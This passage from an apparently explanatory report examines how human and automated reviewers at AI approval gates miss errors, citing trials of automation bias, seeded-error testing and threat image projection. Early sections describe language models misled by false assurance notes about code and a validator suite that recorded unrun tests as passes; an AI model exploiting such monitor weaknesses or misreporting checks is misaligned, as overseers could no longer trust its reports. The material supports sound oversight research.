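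False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others, compared with true notes about the same lines of code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Models told that a check was missing tended to look for it and find it, while models told that a check was present tended to accept the claim. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

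Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The best such instruction looked promising on the first set of code but failed on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes had failed the check, worked better. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second was half as large and could have been due to chance.

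An earlier trial by Liu and Gao is relevant to any gate that uses a checklist. A model working step by step judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly. When the researchers presented the analyser's notes as a checklist, the model judged only five or six correctly, because it declared more functions safe after reaching the end of the list.

The study covers language models reading isolated functions, and nobody has shown that committees behave the same way. But approval files consist largely of assurances, such as that the data are complete, that the test patients were not in the training set, and that no subgroup did worse. If reviewers or their software have time to verify only some of the file, these assurances are the statements to start with, because an alarm already gives somebody a reason to look and an assurance doesn't.

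### What it means that an automated check passed

A check can also be worthless without being false. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 automated checks on an AI system that builds interactive software from users' requests, to find out which were good enough to block a release. Xu counted how often each check had raised an alarm on builds that turned out to be broken and on builds that turned out to be acceptable.

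| Check | Alarms on broken builds | Alarms on acceptable builds |
|---|---|---|
| Script error | 63 of 235 (27%) | 15 of 315 (5%) |
| Engine metadata | 57 of 175 (33%) | 28 of 175 (16%) |
| Interaction test | 50 of 235 (21%) | 73 of 315 (23%) |
| Editable schema | 174 of 175 (99%) | 175 of 175 (100%) |
| Blank frame (two versions) | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 |

Only the script-error and engine-metadata checks clearly separated the broken builds from the acceptable ones. Two other checks showed weak signs of separating them, and nine showed none, including three that had never raised an alarm.

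Passing even the best check is only weak evidence that a build works. If 10% of builds are broken, a build that passes the script-error check still has about an 8% chance of being broken, and most of the builds the check flags would not be broken.

The blank-frame check was meant only to detect blank screens, but it raised no alarm on any of 90 builds that people had labelled as blank. It sampled a few points on the screen and looked for almost uniform colour. Xu found that adjusting the threshold would not have fixed the check, because overall brightness barely distinguishes blank screens from good ones.

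Worse, the system recorded some tests as passes when they had not run. Across four samples, it skipped tests on 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones because it classified those builds as unsafe to probe. No check that needed a running build could therefore catch more than about 84% of the broken ones. A hospital could make the same mistake by dropping patients with incomplete readings from a calibration test, if those patients are often the sickest.

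Xu studied a single system over a short period. "Broken" meant that an AI judge had rejected the build or a user had complained, so the labels are imperfect too. A check that fails this screen may still detect a real problem that rarely affects users. But the method takes little effort, and reviewers at any gate can use it. For every automated check in the file, they can ask how often it raised an alarm on known bad cases, how often it did so on known good ones, and how often it ran. The log needs separate entries for "alarm", "ran without alarm" and "did not run", because a green tick that could mean either of the last two is not evidence of safety.

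### Evidence that the public never sees

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to private evidence when it reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophe from its own models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development.

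Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR also used private information from a previous review. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. METR was judging the argument, so the risk may still have been very low.

METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix explaining how it did the review and what changed between versions. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Other gate reviewers could include a similar appendix so that readers can see whether the reviewers softened their view after talking to the developer, and why.

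Private evidence can matter even when it doesn't change the verdict, because it can change the reasons for the verdict. Suppose a developer's public report rates a model's risk as low because the monitoring is good. The private records show that the monitoring is weak, but also that the model isn't capable enough to do great harm. The risk is still low, but the approval should not last as long, because it now depends on the model's limited capability, and that reasoning won't apply to a more capable model. Good monitoring might have contained the next model too. Someone who had read only the public report could easily miss the need for a shorter approval.

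A reviewer who depends on the developer for private evidence can't be sure what else the developer holds. METR's review came out on 8 May, about three months after the February report. A review on that timetable can serve as a gate only if the developer delays deployment until the review is finished.

### What the rules require of reviewers

Rules on independent review differ most in how far away from the developer the reviewer must be.

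US banking regulators introduced the best-known standard in 2011, in guidance called SR 11-7. They asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning objective, critical analysis by reviewers with the right incentives, competence and influence. These reviewers, who could be bank employees, should have no stake in whether the model passes, understand it well enough to find its weaknesses, and have enough standing to get managers to change it. Regulators revise such guidance, so a bank that cites effective challenge in 2026 should check which text now applies to it and whether that text covers the kind of AI under review.

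An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use and write an impact assessment, which includes an independent review by someone in the agency who did not take part in developing the system. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model must test it another way, such as by sending it queries and examining the answers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in some circumstances, so anyone checking a federal review should ask whether any were waived.

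Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making draws reviewers from further outside the organisation. It sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. From the second level up, a department must obtain a peer review from at least one qualified expert, who may come from another government body, a university, a research organisation or a contractor. The highest level requires two experts. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal can replace the expert review. The department must also publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live.

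An organisation can comply with any of these three rules and still fail some of the five checks. The bank standard deals with influence but lets the reviewer and the developer share an employer. The federal rule excludes the developers from reviewing, but the reviewer may still report to an official who wants the system running. Canada requires publication, which makes a weak review embarrassing, but its experts have no veto, and a contractor whom the department chose and paid would satisfy the rule.

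### The case for in-house reviewers

People inside the organisation know things that outsiders take months to learn. A hospital's own engineer may know that one ward enters blood pressure an hour late, and that the model's training data came from before the ward changed its software. In-house reviewers can also see confidential records without negotiating access, and will still be there for the next version. Under the 2011 bank guidance, developers and users may be the best people to do some validation work, but an independent party must review that work critically.

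Internal reviews can be sound. Amsterdam's own analysts found the bias in Smart Check after an outside consultancy had approved the project. Epic's figures for its second sepsis model held up well when independent researchers checked them. Outsiders can also have a stake in the result. A consultancy that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be agreeable, and unlike an employee, it can leave without dealing with the consequences.

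One reply is that inside knowledge is useful only if somebody applies it. The builders of the system that Xu studied had the records they needed to discover that nine of their 13 checks showed no sign of separating good builds from bad, but they found out only when someone ran the comparison. The other reply is that insiders may have incentives to stay quiet. The engineer who knows about the late blood pressure readings may also know that mentioning them will delay a colleague's project by three months. Expertise doesn't remove that pressure, and a reviewer who feels it may not admit it, just as the estate agents didn't.

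The second reply seems stronger for readers of an approval file, who can check expertise on a CV but can't see what someone chose not to mention.

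## Which changes make case reviewers catch more errors

If the gate reviewers judge the triage model for themselves and find that nurses accept too many of its wrong levels, they can refuse the model or ask the hospital to change how nurses work with it. Researchers have tested several such changes. The usual difficulty is that a change that makes people reject more wrong advice can also make them reject more right advice.

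If a triage model is wrong for 5% of patients, a one-percentage-point rise in the rate at which reviewers override correct advice cancels out a 19-point fall in the rate at which they accept wrong advice. Judging a remedy therefore requires results for both rates, which few published tests give.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

In a judge-first procedure, the nurse enters a level before the model's level appears. The nurse then has an independent answer to compare with the recommendation, and a mismatch should prompt a second look at the patient. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, which is any step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think.

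Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reported an early success. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs, in which they answered first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

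When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so cognitive forcing reversed a little under half of the drop in correct choices.

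Accuracy across all meals was 57% with cognitive forcing and 56% without it. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on meals with a correct suggestion was about 67% with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. This five-point drop is a rough estimate and may be due to chance. If it is real, cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy with any model that is wrong in fewer than about one case in five.

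The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the result is not specific to judging first. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that drops a procedure because nurses find it annoying may therefore lose one that helps them catch errors.

In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, judging each recording before seeing the AI system's answer did not help people with medical training. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see the system's answer, "normal" or "abnormal", before hearing each recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it before seeing the system's answer. They could then replay the recording as often as they liked before giving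 a final answer.

The researchers told all participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 0% in the fourth and last, and the participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%.

In the last block, the judge-first group got 52% right and the AI-first group got 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group, a gap that large would occur by chance in a single block nearly one time in ten, so the trial does not establish that judging first is harmful. But any benefit in that block is probably small, since the plausible effect of judging first ranges from 27 percentage points worse to about 2 points better.

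The judge-first group's first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the earlier ones, so the group had not become worse at the task. The system was always wrong by then, so following it could only replace right answers with wrong ones. The group still followed it, changing right answers they had entered moments before.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed. In the last block, the picture of each heart sound came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants an extra clue.

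Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell over the blocks, and sooner than their trust in the system, even though those answers were no less accurate. Because they had heard that the system was 96% accurate, they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. If so, judging first gives people an independent answer but no reason to defend it.

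The trial has limits. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants couldn't examine a patient or read a chart. The blocks always came in the same order, and few real systems fail as completely as this one did. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the wrong answers in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures.

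The difference between the two studies may come from how easy the advice was to check. In the meal study, the AI overlooked an ingredient that anyone could see on the plate. A faint heart murmur is much harder to verify, so a doctor who disagrees with the system has little evidence to determine whether the system is right. A triage nurse faces both situations, because a low blood pressure reading is on the screen but a subtle case of sepsis may have no obvious sign.

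Judging first also takes time. An extra 30 seconds for each of 10,000 patients adds about 83 hours of nursing. Judging first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when given before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. That fits the dermatologists who judged first and then kept 90% of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

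There are still reasons to use the procedure. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, and the recorded first answers show what staff would have decided without the model.

### Accuracy figures and warning lights

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, which changes what people notice but leaves them free to decide. Their randomised trial included 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

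One group also saw a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for the case at hand, based on how confident three language models were in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if it reached 100%.

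Qazi and colleagues found that doctors given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging because the doctors were already trained and the cues take only seconds to read. For comparison, flawed advice lowered scores by about 12 points in the team's 2025 trial, though that trial used different doctors and an older model.

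The score can't go into the formula for final errors because it combines the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, and it averages cases with good and bad advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. The score does not show how often doctors rejected good advice because the light was red or orange. Doctors also saw the two cues together, so nobody knows whether the accuracy figure helped. In the heart-sound trial, an accuracy figure of 96% may have done harm.

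Testing with planted errors may also overstate how well the traffic light works. One of the three models behind the light was GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. It had a fair chance of spotting an error that researchers had planted, but it may be as confident in its own mistakes as in its right answers. The other two models may share some of those mistakes. A green light beside a wrong recommendation could then make a doctor more likely to accept it. Before a hospital relies on such a light, the gate reviewers should ask how often it was green on errors that the model made itself.

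### Explanations of the model's answer

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer see when a model's answer is based on bad reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, partly so that clinicians can check it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure, using written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. They then saw predictions from ordinary models in some cases and deliberately biased models in others. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

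Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heatmap for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, in areas outside the lungs that are irrelevant to pneumonia. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

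The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference could easily be chance, since the heatmaps' effect could plausibly range from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The ordinary models raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The heatmaps did not noticeably reduce people's use of good advice, but there is no good evidence that they protected anyone from bad advice.

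A smaller study of heatmap-style explanations had a similar result. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the scan. Adding the highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over the prediction alone.

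Written explanations may work differently. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI advice, and the other three each got advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed | Right diagnoses followed |
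|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% right | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% | 81% to 90% |
| List of five | 65% right | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% | 75% to 88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% right | 12.2 points | 30% | 91% to 94% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, the figures refer to the top diagnosis.

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The last two columns support that conclusion when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis. Radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis, which came with almost no explanation, though they followed more of the right ones. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made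 its advice more accurate. The step-by-step format kept an advantage when the researchers adjusted for this, but not when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

The poor result for the list is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. Part of the difference may come from the cases, because the top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases for the list and in four for the step-by-step reasoning. Still, a gate reviewer should not assume that showing more options encourages more independent thought.

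Another approach is to have the model argue for both answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and let them question GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers. When the model's own answer was wrong, these participants were more accurate than the others, though this came from an exploratory analysis. Reading both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. It made people move less towards the model's answer, but there was no clear sign that they had become better at telling when that answer was wrong.

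### How much work it takes to disagree

Polish caseworkers had to type a justification whenever they changed a profile, and they changed fewer than 1% of profiles. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 people in the United States. The participants checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and made some wrong. Half of the participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while the other half also had to type the right one.

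People who had to type as well as flag marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Harvard Data Science Review, 2026) presents this as one of its two main findings. But they also wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for people who only had to flag, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. The extra work made people more likely to accept figures, whether right or wrong, without making them less accurate overall.

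Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. The triage model is wrong far less often, so if the nurses behaved like these participants, requiring a typed justification for each change would probably reduce their total number of errors. It would also leave more of the model's dangerous errors uncorrected, which may outweigh that benefit. A hospital could let nurses raise a patient's urgency with one tap and ask for a reason only when they lower it. This would discourage only the changes that could leave a sick patient waiting, but the experiment didn't test it.

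A lighter workload would not have helped participants catch every error. They caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that broke one of the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of each screen. They spent about as long on the wrong figures as on the right ones, so nothing seems to have alerted them to look harder.

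Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week before the test. Those with a more negative view accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also flagged more correct figures. Most of the figures in the test were wrong, so scepticism was bound to improve accuracy. Sceptics might do worse with a model that is usually right, so this result is a poor reason to select nurses by their opinion of AI.

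### Accountability and pay

Paying people to be accurate has not worked in these experiments. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, more than a third of the basic payment, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. It had no meaningful effect. Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants about a possible £6 bonus, which also had no significant effect. Participants in both studies may already have been trying their best. A small bonus for an anonymous online worker is also very different from a nurse's responsibility for a patient.

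The original experiments on automation bias tested a kind of accountability similar to professional responsibility. In Skitka's simulated flying task, students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports a benefit among people who perceived themselves as accountable.

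With professional pilots, however, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Analyzing the results afterwards, they found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. An airline can tell its pilots they are accountable but can't be sure they will feel it. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that most research on accountability concerns how people deal with other people, and very little concerns automation.

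Accountability can also increase deference if it applies only to disagreement. The Polish caseworkers feared having to defend a changed profile, but nobody asked them to defend an unchanged one. If a hospital reviews only the cases in which a nurse overrode the model, the nurse is safest confirming every level. Reviewing a random sample of confirmed levels as well would remove that incentive and find some of the errors that nurses had confirmed.

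### Training

Skitka's experiment with pairs of students also tested training. Students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to report. That makes sense, because a trained nurse can question a wrong level on the screen but has nothing to question when a sepsis alert never appears.

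Doctors with general training in AI can still be misled by flawed advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even after a 20-hour course, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the model was optional and about 70% of the doctors did so. The nudge trial only admitted doctors with at least ten hours of training, and the cues still improved their scores, so training had not prevented all their errors.

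Letting people see the model fail is a common training idea, but brief exposure may not be enough. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all correct for half of their participants and all wrong for the other half. This had no meaningful effect on how people handled the other seven. They did not tell participants which figures were wrong, so training that points out and explains each error might work better.

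### What a gate can reasonably require

The evidence justifies asking for changes that are easy to make and unlikely to do harm. Gate reviewers can require that raising a patient's urgency takes no more effort than confirming the level the model recommends, and that supervisors review confirmed levels as well as changed ones. They can require training that covers automation bias and shows examples of this model's errors. If the vendor offers explanations or confidence signals, gate reviewers can ask how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice with and without these features, because reports that users found the explanations helpful don't answer that question.

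Having the nurses judge every patient before they see the model's recommendation is harder to justify, because it takes the most time and failed in the trial closest to clinical work. It is more reasonable to do this for a random sample of patients, mainly to learn how the nurses judge without the model.

Gate reviewers can require a remedy without assuming that it will work. In the hospital example, an acceptance rate of 75% and a wrongful override rate of 2% led to 565 errors, compared with 500 for the model alone. The gate reviewers might add a judge-first procedure and assume that it will work as well as cognitive forcing did in the meal study, where people followed a quarter fewer of the wrong suggestions. The estimated acceptance rate would then fall to about 56% and the total to 471 errors, so the nurses would appear to improve on the model.

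If the procedure instead works as it did in the heart-sound trial, the total stays at 565 or rises. If acceptance falls to 56% but the nurses also begin to override 3% of the right levels, the total is 566. An approval that assumes the fall to 56% would rest on a result from people looking at photographs of food. The gate reviewers should use 565 until the hospital has measured the acceptance and override rates with its own nurses, on this model and at their normal workload.

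## How to test people and model together before release

The hospital can measure both rates in a joint test. Its own nurses triage patients with the model's help, and the testers already know the right answers. The test has seven steps.

1. Write down which of the model's failures nurses should catch. "Nurses will correct the model" is too vague to test. The list for the triage model might have four entries: a low level despite clearly abnormal readings, a low level for a patient who looks ill but has normal readings, a missing sepsis alert, and a needlessly high level. For each entry, name what the nurse could see or ask that would reveal the failure. If there is nothing, the gate reviewers can't count the nurse as a safeguard against it.

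2. Recruit typical users. In its 2016 guidance on human-factors testing, which examines how people use a device, the FDA recommended at least 15 people from each distinct group of users and advised manufacturers not to use their own employees. The hospital needs night staff, new nurses and agency nurses as well as the enthusiasts who volunteer first. They should get the same training as everyone else, then a break of at least an hour and perhaps a day or more, because people forget.

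3. Record decisions with and without the model. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the nurses would have done better alone.

4. Insert seeded errors of every kind on the list. The best ones are mistakes that the model really made on earlier patients, since errors that testers invent may be easier to spot.

5. Measure the wrong-advice acceptance rate and the wrongful override rate from what the nurses did. Interviews can add to this but not replace it, because, as the FDA warned, people may make several errors without noticing any.

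6. Compare the rates with limits that the gate reviewers wrote down before the test. Reviewers who set the limits afterwards can choose ones that the model happens to meet.

7. Approve the model, restrict it to the uses where it met the limits, send it back for redesign, or refuse it.

### Recorded patients or live ones

A silent run provides nurses' unaided decisions and the model's mistakes on the same live patients, but it can't show whether nurses defer to the model. If the run covers 2,000 patients and the model gets 5% wrong, the testers have about 100 real errors to choose from. The clinicians who decide the right answers must not see the model's levels, or their deference may hide some of those errors.

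The testers can then replay these patients' cases in a simulation, showing the model's level on the screen to nurses who did not treat them. The FDA advised including anything that might affect how people use the device, such as distractions, several alarms at once or other tasks. For triage, a realistic simulation needs a queue and a ringing phone. The FDA did not accept final tests in which participants think aloud, because people don't normally work that way. Written records leave out how the patient looks, so the testers need video or actors to test for errors that only the patient's appearance would reveal.

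Some errors appear only with live patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between experiments in which doctors read stored images and live scanning, in which the operator chooses the images the AI receives. Triage nurses similarly influence what the model receives, because they type in the main complaint. A simulation that supplies the complaint ready-made can't reveal errors that start with what the nurse types. A supervised pilot with live patients is therefore still necessary, but it should come after the simulation.

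Seeding errors on live patients is dangerous, so it is safer to test with recorded cases. With live patients, software could correct the wrong urgency level as soon as the nurse confirms it, but a fault in that software could leave a very sick patient waiting.

### The same nurses or different ones

If each nurse works both with and without the model, the test needs fewer nurses, because differences in skill largely cancel out. However, nurses may remember patients they have already seen. The pathology experiment described earlier left two weeks between the two readings, but a hospital can avoid the problem by splitting the patients into two sets. Half the nurses triage the first set with the model and the second set without it, and the other half do the reverse. Every patient then appears in both conditions, but no nurse sees the same patient twice. Within each half, some nurses should start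 with the model and others without it, so that practice and tiredness don't favour one condition.

Using different nurses in each condition prevents habits learned with the model from affecting the unaided decisions. But if the groups are small, a few unusually good nurses in one group could create a difference that looks like an effect of the model.

Asking each nurse for a level just before the model's level appears is a judge-first procedure, and it may change how nurses respond to the model. The hospital should collect unaided decisions this way only if nurses will also work this way after release.

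### How common to make the errors

At the model's real error rate of 5%, the testers need 1,200 triage decisions to include 60 wrong levels. If they make 30% of the levels wrong, as in the mammogram experiment, they need only 200.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates why testers add extra errors. If 2% of items are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one of them changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points. Testers can instead include equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, but they must reweight the results to match real use. Suppose nurses accept 20% of wrong levels and override 2% of right ones. Their final error rate would be 7.4% in a test where 30% of levels are wrong, but 2.9% in daily use, where 5% are wrong.

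Reweighting adjusts for the extra errors in the test but not for their effect on the nurses' behaviour. A nurse who finds a wrong level on every third patient will probably start looking for more. In visual search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A test with many errors can therefore make nurses look more vigilant than they will be with a model that is usually right.

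### False threats in airport X-rays

Airport security has the same problem, because real bombs are so rare that managers can't judge screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately reveals that the threat was false, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Missing a false threat endangers nobody, because it exists only in the picture.

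*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the false threats also caught more of the real items. A screener whose score on the false threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that seeded errors can show which reviewers are more vigilant.

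The scores on inserted threat images overstated how many real threats screeners would catch. Screeners caught about 79% of the real items in the covert tests and a larger share of the inserted images. Buser and colleagues suggest that some inserted images are unrealistically easy to spot, and cite earlier research in which screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, also warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method.

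Seeded triage errors can look artificial too. If the screen shows level 5 for a patient in cardiac arrest, the nurse will guess that it is a test. The testers can check by mixing seeded errors with the model's own and asking a nurse outside the test to pick out the seeded ones. If the nurse does better than chance, the seeded errors need to be more realistic.

Being observed may also inflate the results. The screeners knew that the software was monitoring them, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The FDA similarly warned that participants in tests during a device's development may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful. Airports also use false threats to keep screeners alert by making threats more common and giving feedback. If a hospital seeds errors during the test and stops at release, its reviewers may become less vigilant than they were in the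 test. Buser and colleagues did not compare screening with and without false threats, so their study can't show how large that drop would be.

A hospital can reduce these effects by keeping errors close to their real rate, running sessions as long as a normal shift and giving no feedback until the end. It has to tell the nurses that they are taking part in a test, but not how many levels are wrong. The testers could also make 5% of levels wrong in one part of the test and 15% in another. If nurses accept a larger share of the wrong levels in the 5% part, the gate reviewers should use the results from that part and treat even those as slightly optimistic.

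Buser and colleagues could not calculate how often the airport's screeners raised false alarms, which is one of the two rates that a gate needs. The system recorded only the total number of rejected bags without a false threat, and screeners had rejected many of those for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. The false alarm rate matters because a screener who pressed the alarm for every bag would have caught every false threat. The hospital therefore has to score the nurses' decisions as carefully when the level is right as when it is wrong.

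### How many seeded errors are enough

If nurses catch all 60 seeded errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. With a true miss rate of p, the chance of no misses in 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of seeded errors gives roughly the same upper limit.

| Result | Observed miss rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 15 | 0% | Up to 18% |
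| 0 misses in 60 | 0% | Up to 5% |
| 12 misses in 60, from 60 nurses | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| 12 misses in 60, from 15 nurses | 20% | 10% to 35% |
| 12 misses in 60, from 6 nurses | 20% | 8% to 41% |

All the ranges use 95% confidence. They are wider when fewer nurses supply the cases, because a nurse who misses one error is more likely to miss another. The table allows for this by dividing the number of seeded errors by 1 + (m − 1) × c, where m is the number of errors each nurse sees and c is the share of the variation in misses that comes from differences between nurses. It assumes that c is 0.2, so 60 errors seen by six nurses count as only about 21 independent ones.

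Suppose 15 nurses each triage 80 patients with the model, which recommends the wrong level for four of each nurse's patients. Together, the nurses make 60 decisions on wrong levels and 1,140 on right ones. If they accept 12 of the wrong levels and override 23 of the right ones, the wrongful override rate is about 2%, with a plausible range of 1.3% to 3.0% before allowing for differences between nurses. At these rates, nurses using the model would be expected to make about 290 errors per 10,000 patients. If the rates of wrongful overrides and wrongful acceptances were both at the top of their ranges, the nurses would make about 460 errors, still fewer than the 500 the model would make alone.

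If six nurses produced the same results, the cautious total would be about 490, and differences in how often each nurse overrides the model could easily raise it above 500. Recruiting more nurses therefore helps more than giving each nurse more patients. Each nurse needs a little over five hours to triage 80 patients with the model and another 80 without it, at two minutes per patient.

Sixty errors split evenly among the four kinds on the list give only 15 of each. If approval depends on nurses noticing missing sepsis alerts, catching all 15 is weak evidence because the true miss rate could still be 18%. The testers should add more errors of the kind that matters most. When they calculate the overall acceptance rate, they should weight each kind by how common it was in the silent run.

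The test also can't identify which nurses are good at catching errors. At the airport, each screener's score needed about 100 false threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. This held only while screeners caught fewer than 90% of the false threats. In the first half-year of data, a reliability of 0.9 required 357 false threats per screener. At a 5% error rate, a nurse would have to triage 2,000 patients to see 100 wrong levels. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data and using a large, representative collection of threats.

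Testers need much larger samples to check for rare failures of the model itself, such as giving level 5 to a patient who needs resuscitation. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,700 cases in total. Past records can supply these cases because no nurse has to take part, but the patients must resemble those for whom the failure would matter, such as patients with sepsis rather than sprained ankles.

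The testers can estimate how often the model's errors will get past nurses by multiplying the model's error rate by the share of seeded errors that nurses accept. If the model gives a dangerously low level to 1 in 200 patients and nurses accept a fifth of those levels, about 1 patient in 1,000 ends up with one. The estimate is reliable only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the model's own.

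### Turning the result into a decision

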